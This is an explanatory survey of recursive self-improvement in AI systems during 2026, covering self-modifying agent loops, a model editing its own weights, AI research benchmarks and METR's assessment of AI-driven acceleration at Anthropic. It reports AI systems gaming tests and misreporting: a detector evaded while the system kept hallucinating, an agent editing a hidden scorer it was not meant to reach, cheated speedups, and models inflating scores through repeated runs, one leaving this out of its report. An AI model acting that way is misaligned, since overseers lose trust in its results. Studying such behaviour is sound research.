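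The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent that is better at fixing software is also better at modifying agents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that avoids this assumption by rating an agent on how well its whole line of descendants performs. If agent A scores 40 percent and its descendants average 42, while agent B scores 35 and its descendants average 48, the system favours B as a parent. Another successor, Hyperagents, lets agents edit the procedure that produces modifications, parts of which the Darwin Gödel Machine did not let them edit.

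The Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes gamed its tests too. When the goal was to reduce hallucination, in which a model makes things up, it sometimes got around the detector and kept hallucinating. Newer systems try to make such shortcuts harder. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a survey of the year's experiments, describes one, RRSI, that limits the size of each edit and uses a critic to reject edits aimed at a particular benchmark.

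AI companies run similar loops on their own tools. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report by the Chinese company MiniMax, describes how its model M2.7 went through 100 rounds of analysing failures, changing a programming scaffold and testing the result, without human involvement during the run. One of the additions detected when an agent was repeating the same steps. The scaffold's performance improved by 30 percent on MiniMax's in-house tests, so it is hard to know how much of the gain would carry over to other work.

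### A full loop in AIDE²

AIDE², from the company Weco AI, is a more careful test. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, set out to improve a research agent, a scaffold that lets a language model rewrite code again and again to raise a given score. *Beneath the Surface* (2026), a comparison of four self-modifying systems, divides loops of this sort into seven operations, from selecting a parent to recording the outcome. In AIDE², a full round works roughly as follows:

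1. **Select.** The system takes the research agent with the best grade so far.
2. **Propose.** A second agent, the outer agent, reads the earlier versions and their grades, then rewrites the selected agent's code.
3. **Run.** The new version works on tasks in machine-learning engineering, hard optimisation puzzles and the design of agent scaffolds. It sees a public score for each attempt and chooses one solution to submit when its budget runs out.
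4. **Test.** A separate program scores the submitted solutions on hidden data, and the average is the new version's grade.
5. **Keep or reject.** The new version replaces the old one only if its grade is higher. The system records the grade in either case.

The research agent's code could be changed, including its search method, its memory and its rule for choosing a solution. The language model (Gemini 3 Flash), the budget for each task and the rule for accepting a new version stayed the same. A higher grade therefore couldn't come from a better model or a larger budget.

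The loop ran by itself for eight days. It accepted seven of 99 proposals, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which its engineers had developed over two years, scored 0.749. Five of the improvements came in the first half of the run and two in the second, so progress showed no sign of accelerating. Two more runs accepted two and four changes.

Part of such a rise can be luck. If all 99 proposals were exactly as good as the original agent and random variation in the grades had a standard deviation of 0.02, the best of the 99 would still score about 0.05 higher on average. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the agents on four benchmarks not used in the selection. The final version matched or beat the production agent on all four, which luck in the original grades can't explain.

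One of the four was a physics-based weather forecasting task, unlike any of the selection tasks. On all three attempts, the final version made the same kind of change to the forecasting model's numerical methods and got almost the same large gain. The original and production agents each found a comparable solution at most once. This is evidence against a narrow reading of step 2, but it comes from a single task, and the agent had been selected for finding better code for a measurable goal. An earlier version, from step 47, did slightly better than the final one on this task and on one other benchmark, so not every accepted change helped on every task.

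The most important changes were to search and memory. The original agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution, and could spend its whole budget polishing a mediocre idea. The final version divides its work among five strategies, such as cautious edits and aggressive rewrites. It usually picks one with UCB1, an existing method that in its standard form chooses the strategy i with the highest value of

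$$\bar{x}_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}}$$

Here x̄ᵢ is the strategy's average score, nᵢ is the number of times the agent has tried it, and n is the total number of tries. A strategy averaging 0.70 over 40 tries gets a value of 1.13, while one averaging 0.60 over four tries gets 1.98. The agent therefore tries the second strategy again, because four tries give only a rough estimate of how good it is. The final version also replaced the full history in its prompts with a short summary. This made the prompts 7 to about 50 times shorter and left more of the budget for new attempts.

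These are sensible improvements, but they mostly apply known ideas in a new setting. At least one part of the accepted code never affected which solution the agent chose, because it penalises solutions with suspiciously high scores in a way that never changes the ranking.

In another change, the agent wrote a patch that stopped one task's hidden scoring program from crashing on every test case if any single case failed. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the agent repaired the flaw and didn't exploit it. But the patch could have raised the agent's grade without making it a better researcher, and it shows that the agent's code could affect a test it wasn't supposed to be able to reach.

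Srikanth and colleagues measured cheating separately, on tasks in which the agents had to speed up small programs for graphics chips. They counted cases where a program ran faster in the isolated test but the gain didn't carry over to training a real network. The rate fell from 55 percent for the original agent to 32 percent for the final one, although the loop had never selected for honesty. The production agent's rate was 39 percent, a difference of three cases out of 38 from the final agent.

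### Whether the improved agent improves agents better

During those eight days, the outer agent that wrote the changes was Weco's production agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7. Its own code never changed, so the main run shows a fixed agent improving another agent of similar design. It couldn't have shown a system getting better at improving itself.

In what they call an ignition test, Srikanth and colleagues put the self-improved agent from step 47 in the outer role, where it worked on improving a research agent, and compared it with the production agent. Each made three runs of 50 steps from the same starting research agent. The average final grades were 0.780 for the self-improved agent and 0.782 for the production agent. The self-improved agent got close to its final level after about 20 steps and the production agent after about 40, but three runs each are too few to establish a difference,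 and more would have been prohibitively expensive. The production agent was also a demanding comparison. The test didn't include the original, simpler agent, and the self-improved agent may well have been a better improver than that one.

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about the whole field in a September survey with the same title as Chen, Wang and Qu's. They find that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones, but that the studies don't establish unrestricted self-improvement or improvement that reliably accelerates. They identify the main constraints as the quality of feedback, interactions between changes and the lack of independent validation. AIDE² is an example of the interaction problem, because Srikanth and colleagues can't tell which parts of the final agent are responsible for its performance.

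### Agents that choose the data and the training method

Changing a scaffold does not change the model inside it. In other experiments, AI agents decide how to train a model. This is usually a separate model, so the work is closer to automated engineering than to strict self-programming.

In the narrowest of these experiments, the agent could change only the training data. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, fixed the model, the training code, the tests and the computing budget, and let an agent choose the mixture of data. The agent's best mixture scored 62.8 percent overall, compared with 58.8 percent for the best mixture the company's researchers had found after more than 200,000 hours of computing on high-end chips. The agent also ran experiments to challenge some of the researchers' earlier conclusions and found flaws in the benchmarks. The result supports the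 argument about data in part, since better data improved the model on a fixed budget, but the improvement came from choosing the data rather than adding more of the same.

*A-Evolve-Training* (2026) gave agents more freedom, letting them revise both the data and the code for post-training, the stages that follow pretraining, on a model with 30 billion weights. The team began with specialised agents for data, training and evaluation, which passed work along like members of a human research group, but later switched to identical workers with no memory of their own. A successful recipe changed only the policy that guided later attempts, and never the shared starting code, so one misleading success couldn't corrupt the code that all the other attempts started from.

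The system detected that the measure it used to compare recipes had become misleading, and it changed what it counted as evidence. Human researchers have to do this regularly, and most self-improvement loops can't. It also raises the difficulty that Zenil and colleagues described for systems that can rewrite their own tests, because something outside the system still has to show that the new measure is better. The team has since run its loop on models with 120 and 550 billion weights, but it had no comparable human recipe at those sizes, so the quality of those results is unknown.

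*EvoTrainer* (2026) describes an agent that revises the reinforcement learning recipe for a model and also part of its own tooling, the diagnostic software that interprets each training run. This software and the agent's stored skills carry over from one version to the next. In mathematics, coding and software engineering, the resulting models matched or exceeded those that human engineers had trained. These results don't by themselves show that the later diagnostic tools led to larger gains than the earlier ones.

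### A model that edits its own weights

The most literal case of self-programming comes from *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* by Fan, He and colleagues (2026), who gave a language model access to its own weights, its graded answers to practice math problems, and a limited number of test runs. The model could write code that changed the weights, but the software blocked every standard training method, changes to the input and output layers, and changes that only rescaled a whole block of weights.

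The model in the main experiments, Qwen3.5, had 27 billion weights. In one session, it noticed that 80.5 percent of its answers ran out of room before finishing, while 96 percent of the finished ones were correct. It compared its internal activity on finished and unfinished answers and calculated the direction u in which they differed. It then changed two blocks of weights W in an early layer:

$$W \leftarrow W - 0.05\,uu^{\top}W$$

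If the layer would have added 10 units in the direction u, it now adds 9.5, and everything at right angles to u stays the same. On 490 new problems, with eight answers to each, accuracy rose from 57.2 to 58.3 percent.

Fan and colleagues then added a safeguard. Before the model submitted an edit, their software tested it once on practice problems that the model couldn't otherwise use, and the model decided whether to go ahead. In the first eight sessions with this check, the model withdrew five times and submitted three edits. The best edit raised accuracy by 6.6 points, to 63.8 percent. It increased one setting by the same amount in every linear-attention layer, a type of layer that keeps a running summary of the text. The setting affects how quickly the layer forgets earlier text.

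Fewer answers hit the length limit after this edit. In one example from Fan and colleagues, the original model repeated a sentence 549 times until it reached the limit, while the edited model answered the question. The gain therefore seems to come largely from reducing this kind of repetition, not from new mathematical knowledge. The change is still useful and lasting, and the model found it without being told which weights to look at.

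Accuracy rose each time the model submitted an edit, but the gains did not compound. Every session started from the original weights, and each new edit replaced the previous one, so the experiment doesn't test whether the edited model had become better at editing itself.

Fan and colleagues also tried smaller models from the same family. In a second task, they replaced eight rows of weights in a copy of each model with strong noise and asked the undamaged model to repair the copy. The table gives accuracy on new problems before and after each edit.

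| Model size | Editing its own weights | Repairing a damaged copy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | made no edit | made no edit |
| 4 billion | withdrew its edits after they failed every test | 0% to 0% |
| 9 billion | 47.5% to 0% | 0% to 0% |
| 27 billion, same answer length | withdrew its edit | 0% to 33% |
| 27 billion, shorter answers in the session | 57.2% to 58.3% | not part of this session |

The 4- and 9-billion-weight models added random noise to their weights, much like the random changes that had ruined Eurisko's heuristics. The largest model took a measurement before each edit and dropped edits that failed. In the repair task, it identified the damaged block from its largest weight, which was 1,397 times the typical one. It limited the extreme values there and, as a precaution, in 19 other blocks. The precaution was a mistake, since limiting only the damaged block would have brought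 accuracy to 55 percent, close to the undamaged model's 58.5 percent.

Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. The repair results support this, but the evidence on self-improvement is weaker. No model improved itself under the conditions that all four sizes shared. The largest did so only when its answers were limited to a shorter length, which let it run many more tests. The smaller models had one session each on their own weights.

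### AI agents as AI researchers

Most of these systems adjusted something until a score went up. An AI that could design its own successor would also need to find new training methods. Several benchmarks now test how close agents come to that.

Some of the tests are small enough to run on one chip. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on LessWrong, describes a contest to train an image classifier to 94 percent accuracy as fast as possible. According to the title, Anthropic's Fable beat the previous record and also gamed the task's rules. In PostTrainBench, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues gave agents a small base model, a target benchmark and a ten-hour limit. The agents made real progress but lagged behind human experts and sometimes cheated, according to An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement's *PostTrainBench* (2026).

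*AI4AI-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can improve learning algorithms. It contains ten research projects, each with a working method for training a model that the agent must improve. The agent has four hours to write code, and the code has twelve hours to run. A hidden test then scores the result on a scale where the existing method gets 0.1 and the best achievable result gets 1. Across 29 configurations of six AI systems, the average score was 0.166. The best system scored 0.250, about a sixth of the way from the existing method to the best achievable result.

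Part of the shortfall may be that many agents never tried to change how the model learned. Of the 263 submissions that changed anything, 141 left the learning method alone and averaged 0.126, while the 122 that changed it averaged 0.226. When agents had more time to reason, the share that changed the learning method rose from 8 to 64 percent, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. Agents with the least time to reason made the existing methods slightly worse. Even those with the most time mostly recovered a competent standard method and didn't invent a better one.

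Epoch AI's InnovationEval, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), tests invention more directly. Epoch chose a recent paper on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method by which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither Fable 5 nor OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had seen the paper. Epoch gave each model 3,000 hours of chip time without internet access and asked it to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. It then compared the gains from their methods with those from SDPO.

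By a generous measure, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain, apparently by copying older methods it had access to. Its method slowed training considerably. When Epoch compared scores after similar amounts of time and counted only the legitimate part of the gain, the figure fell to 15 percent. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models had inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from random variation. If someone runs a useless method ten times and reports the best result, that result will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations too high. The transcripts show that both models recognised this, and Fable 5 wrote that its only reason for repeating runs was the hope of a luckier result. Its final report touched on the repetition briefly, while Sol's left it out. An AI system that judged its own improvements this way could keep accepting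 useless changes while its reported scores rose.

Newer models provided an accidental test of how much the right data would help. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and they showed signs of having memorized its details. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but stopped after several failed experiments. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, but none of the three models matched the original result.

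InnovationEval covers only one paper and a handful of attempts, and Owen and Bye stress that the models did far better than those of a year earlier would have. But the later attempts come unusually close to testing the claim about training data in real research. Astra's training data apparently contained the discovery it was supposed to make, which seems to have helped it most. It still fell short, because turning a known idea into a working training method took experimental skill that it didn't get from reading the paper.

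## Evidence from inside AI companies on AI speeding up AI research

Benchmarks such as InnovationEval give an agent one research problem and a fixed budget, but inside AI companies, agents work alongside human researchers every day to develop their own successors. If this work produces better models sooner, and those models then help more, the company is recursively improving itself in the broad sense, which counts people, tests and computers as parts of the system. Anthropic has published several figures on this, and in 2026 it gave METR access to much of its internal data.

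### How much of the work AI does

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024.

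Getting code merged is harder than passing a benchmark. According to a March 2026 study in METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would reject about half of recent AI-written fixes that pass SWE-bench's tests. But at Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge, so the same family of models that wrote the code also does part of the checking.

Lines of code per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, even after Anthropic had its own language models. They rose in 2025, when Claude began to run code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026, when it began to work alone for long periods. This timing suggests that output rose because models could act on a computer and see the results, although training on human code was surely also necessary.

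Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. With each new model, Anthropic repeats a test in which Claude has to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

Anthropic has also given Claude the more open problem of how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Methods were scored by how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. If those two score 60 and 80, a method that reaches 70 closes half of the gap. Two human researchers closed 23 percent in about a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computation. The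 agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken an unproductive detour while working with Claude. It showed various models the session up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51 percent of the comparisons and Mythos Preview won 64 percent. The trend across models is informative, but the percentages overstate how well the models compare with researchers, because Anthropic had picked moments when the human choice was poor.

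Anthropic now publishes a measure of Claude's role across its AI research and development. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that since August 2026 Claude has led 26 percent of this work, up from almost none earlier in the year, and taken some part in more than 90 percent. People still supervise the work that Claude leads. RAND, an American policy research institute, found in October 2026 that no disclosed AI system sets its own research agenda or designs its successors.

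OpenAI tests its models for self-improvement before release. Its tests have included reproducing code changes that its own engineers had made, and diagnosing problems that had each held up a major project for at least a day. OpenAI's staff had already solved these problems, so the tests measure skilled engineering better than they measure invention. In 2025 the company set itself the goals of an automated research intern by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. It says it is making strong progress towards the 2028 goal, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

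### Why faster staff do not make an equally fast company

Anthropic's employees believe AI has made them much faster. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent estimated a fourfold gain in output from Mythos Preview. By October, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated a gain of about twelvefold in informal Slack polls, double their estimate from a few months earlier. METR considers these answers very weak evidence because respondents put little thought into them.

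There are good reasons to distrust such estimates. In a 2025 trial, METR randomly decided which tasks experienced programmers could use AI for. The programmers thought afterwards that AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but they had taken 19 percent longer with it. The tools have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about the effect of AI tools in 2026, but the trial still shows that programmers can misjudge how AI affects their speed. METR (2026) also criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

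Suppose the twelvefold figure is right for the work that AI helps with. The company's overall speed then depends on the rest of the work. If p is the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, and s is the factor by which it does so, the whole process runs faster by

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

Under Amdahl's law, the part of a job that AI does not speed up limits how much faster the whole job can get. If AI makes 80 percent of the work 12 times as fast, a 100-day job takes 20 days for the unchanged part and 6.7 for the rest, which is 3.75 times as fast overall. Even with infinitely fast AI, the job would still take 20 days, so the overall gain cannot exceed a factor of five. If AI makes only half of the work 12 times as fast, the whole job is 1.85 times as fast.

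As Claude produced more code at Anthropic, human review became the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Large training runs also limit how much AI can speed up research, because they take months no matter how quickly someone writes the code for them.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter meaning for "four times as productive". Anthropic would have to be equally willing to keep its AI or trade it for technical staff who could do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The post describes a gain that large as very unlikely. Even if it were real, research might not go four times as fast, because the company would still have the same number of chips for testing its staff's ideas.

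The figures for merged code allow a rougher estimate that doesn't rely on anyone's impressions. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that eight times as much code per person implies that Anthropic's researchers are more than twice as productive, if each line is worth as much as before. A simple economic model shows how such a calculation can work. Let C be the amount of code, K the amount of all other work, and a the importance of code, and suppose that output is proportional to

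$$C^{a}K^{1-a}$$

If K stays the same, eight times as much code doubles the output when a is one third and raises it 2.8 times when a is one half. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the modelling. The assumption about the value of each line is also doubtful, since Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. All of these estimates concern individual researchers, and none measures how quickly the models improve.

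### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, looks at the models' progress directly. METR staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal surveys, and figures on training computation and the efficiency of training methods. They also conducted about 15 interviews. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it access to their models.

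The main public evidence is the trend in the AECI, Anthropic's capability index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains the method, which fits two connected straight lines to the scores of successive models and divides the slope of the later line by the slope of the earlier one. METR found a ratio of 1.9 for Anthropic, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8 and the break between the lines in October 2025. At that ratio, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year after the break as in two years before it.

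Three unreleased models from the second half of 2026 contributed to this result. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 that excluded them in its report on the model Haiku 5.5. Based on all its evidence, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

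METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause progress to speed up. Anthropic kept using more computation, and that growth presumably supported both the old rate of progress and the new one, but it didn't accelerate enough to explain the change.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, with a great deal of uncertainty. The 80 percent refers only to the increase in speed. If progress is now twice as fast as before, Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times the old rate without AI, so AI's help would account for the other 0.8, or about 40 percent of current progress.

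The share due to AI was probably smaller at first. METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025, and a statement by Anthropic supports this. When the company presented Mythos Preview in April 2026, the model's scores were well above the earlier trend. Anthropic interviewed the people responsible and concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research, without significant help from the AI models of the time. In *Claude Mythos #3*, thezvi points out that this conclusion covers only help from earlier models. Any help from Mythos itself would show up in later models.

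More data could also have caused the acceleration. Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a large new collection of data, a hiring spree or a research breakthrough might have started it, but that none of them can explain why it has lasted so long. This is a reasonable argument against a one-time increase in data, but a weaker one against a steady supply of better data, especially if AI helps to produce it. When Claude writes thousands of programming exercises with automatic tests, and the next model trains on them, the gain comes from both AI labour and data. METR saw Anthropic's figures on data efficiency, but the public version of its assessment doesn't separate the contributions of AI labour and data to the acceleration.

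METR also did not find a system that improves itself without human help. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish described METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

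### How far the assessment can be trusted

Outsiders can't check much of this evidence. Under the agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR says the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check, but says publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic are also unsure how the missing evidence fits together, and the METR staff who worked on the project still disagree among themselves.

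The philosopher Toby Ord offers another reading of the public evidence. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier Claude models, and a larger run usually brings a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, Ord finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Rodriguez calls this the strongest objection to METR's finding, but also reports a reply from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who says the benchmark trend was never METR's main reason, just the part that Anthropic didn't redact. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. That may well be true, but readers can't see that evidence to judge the conclusion for themselves.

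Another objection is based on Naam's finding that Mythos broke the trend for Claude models but not for the whole industry. Claude had been well behind OpenAI's models on Epoch's index and had moved narrowly ahead. METR accepts that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its earlier models may have been less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models. Either would fit nostalgebraist's suggestion of a one-off gain from large-scale reinforcement learning. The economist Karthik Tadepalli examined public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's result but ended up convinced by it. METR also repeated its analysis with different benchmarks, models and statistical methods, and nearly every version gave a figure of around two.

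The choice of tasks matters more for the question of general self-programming. A capability index measures success on problems with clear answers, so its growth rate could double while the ability to choose research goals improved more slowly. Naam's figures on real work at OpenAI and Google support this possibility, though they include little data from Anthropic because it hasn't published comparable figures. The index can also understate progress. METR notes that scores on mathematics benchmarks have not risen much faster, even though AI has begun to solve some of the field's most famous problems.

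Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at two years of progress in one year. The company planned to respond to crossing it with stronger protection against theft of its models and closer monitoring of its AI development. In August, its public risk report put the acceleration below that level. METR judged that the report understated the acceleration, and calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from Anthropic's private numbers. Anthropic has since said in a filing for its stock market listing that it has crossed the threshold, based partly on what it expects from its next models.

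### When improvement sustains itself

Research that has sped up once will not necessarily keep speeding up. Suppose a first improvement makes a model more useful for research, and the extra research produces a further improvement r times as large. That one produces another, r² times as large as the first, and so on. If r is below 1, the total is

$$1+r+r^2+r^3+\dots=\frac{1}{1-r}$$

With r = 0.7, each gain is smaller than the last, and together they total about 3.3 times the first. With r = 1.2, the gains keep growing, and the tenth after the first is about six times as large as the first. The value of r can also change. If it starts at 1.2 and falls by 0.1 each round as good ideas become harder to find, a first gain of 10 leads to gains of 12, 13.2, 13.2, 11.9 and 9.5, so growth speeds up and then slows down.

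Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham address this question in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 note for METR on a new paper. The paper models how AI may speed up AI research, and whether the feedback could be strong enough to keep the acceleration going. Models of this type usually build on a standard equation from growth economics:

$$\text{growth rate of } S = R^{\lambda}S^{-\beta}$$

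S is the quality of the software and R is research effort. The exponent λ is below 1 if a second team partly duplicates the first team's work, and β measures how much harder further improvements become as the software gets better. If AI does all the research and R rises in proportion to S, the growth rate of S is proportional to $S^{\lambda-\beta}$. The feedback ratio r in this model is λ/β, and progress speeds up if λ is greater than β. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r is 1.5 and progress accelerates. With β = 0.8, r is 0.75 and each doubling of quality takes longer than the last.

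A shortage of chips can change the answer. If research effort depends equally on AI labour and computation for experiments, and the supply of chips stays fixed, then R is proportional to the square root of S. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r falls from 1.5 to 0.75. The software is as easy to improve as before, but the AI researchers spend more of their time waiting for results, and more training text would not shorten the wait.

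Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could accelerate its own development, discusses the further difficulty that some algorithms show their full value only at large scale. A new network design might save 5 percent of the computation in a small test but 90 percent in the largest training run. Agents that run thousands of small experiments could overlook such a design, and measuring its real value would take a large share of the company's chips. AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips may also achieve less than past progress suggests, because some of the best-known algorithms became valuable only as computing power grew.

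METR's staff had thought a marked acceleration unlikely for similar reasons. According to the German translation in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, they expected diminishing returns and the dependence on computation to hold back progress unless some other input grew remarkably. AI labour now appears to be that input. But the pace could double and stay doubled even with r below 1. Evidence for r above 1 would be a pace that kept rising while computation grew no faster than before. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, but these signs are too recent to establish a trend.

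METR also looked for obstacles that could stop further progress over the next 12 months, and found no significant ones in algorithms, computation or data. It isn't confident in this because its view of the obstacles changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic redacted the analysis, as thezvi points out. Even if a data shortage won't hold Anthropic back soon, that doesn't show that additional data drives its progress.

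### What critics and forecasters expect

In a 2018 essay for the European Parliament, the computer scientist Peter Bentley argued that an AI would not become superintelligent just because it could modify itself. He thought that intelligence develops only in response to suitable challenges, and that more intelligent systems need ever more testing. Anthropic's experience fits his point about testing, since review is now the slow step there. It also shows that AI can take over much of the testing, so the limit may be further away than Bentley expected.

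Salvaggio's objection that gains on checkable work need not carry over to self-direction is harder to answer with the available evidence, because nearly all of Anthropic's measurements concern checkable work. The company concedes that research judgement might be an ability that "cannot come from scaling up training inputs like compute and data", and that getting past that limit could take a new idea, such as a replacement for the transformer. It considers such a limit unlikely because every ability it can measure has kept improving. For example, the success rate on open-ended programming tasks, as judged by a Claude model, rose by 50 percentage points in six months to 76 percent.

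Anthropic also replies that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, rather than from great ideas, and that Claude is already good at this work. If people spent nearly all their time setting directions while AI did the rest, each person could direct far more work. This is a plausible case for faster research, but people at the company would still choose the goals, so it isn't general self-programming.

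The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to side with the sceptics. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) pointed to the large industry that builds exercises to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or a spreadsheet. A system that could learn on the job as people do would not need these exercises. Patel also quoted the researcher Beren Millidge, who thinks benchmark gains owe much to the billions of dollars that companies pay experts to write questions and example answers. If so, data produced much of the improvement, but people had made that data for specific skills. Patel found it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's basic ability to learn would discover how to build a general learner.

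In November 2026, Patel described a change of mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because AI advanced so quickly in mathematics. Mathematical proofs can be checked, so the strength of this evidence depends on whether AI research is similar enough to mathematics.

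Ege Erdil, another researcher, expects a longer wait. In a debate Patel hosted later that month, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation, but also about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kwa's simplified forecasting model from February 2026 predicts that 99 percent of AI research and development will be automated by about 2032. The writer Benjamin Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's own automation figures to Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year.

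Todd's projection assumes that the remaining work will be about as easy to automate as the work Claude already does. The remaining work is mostly choosing problems and judging results, which have the least training data and the fewest automatic checks. Even so, METR's findings have changed the views of some people who expected slower progress. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies risks from AI, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. Greenblatt now says this was seriously wrong and regards METR's assessment as strong evidence for superintelligence within one to two years.
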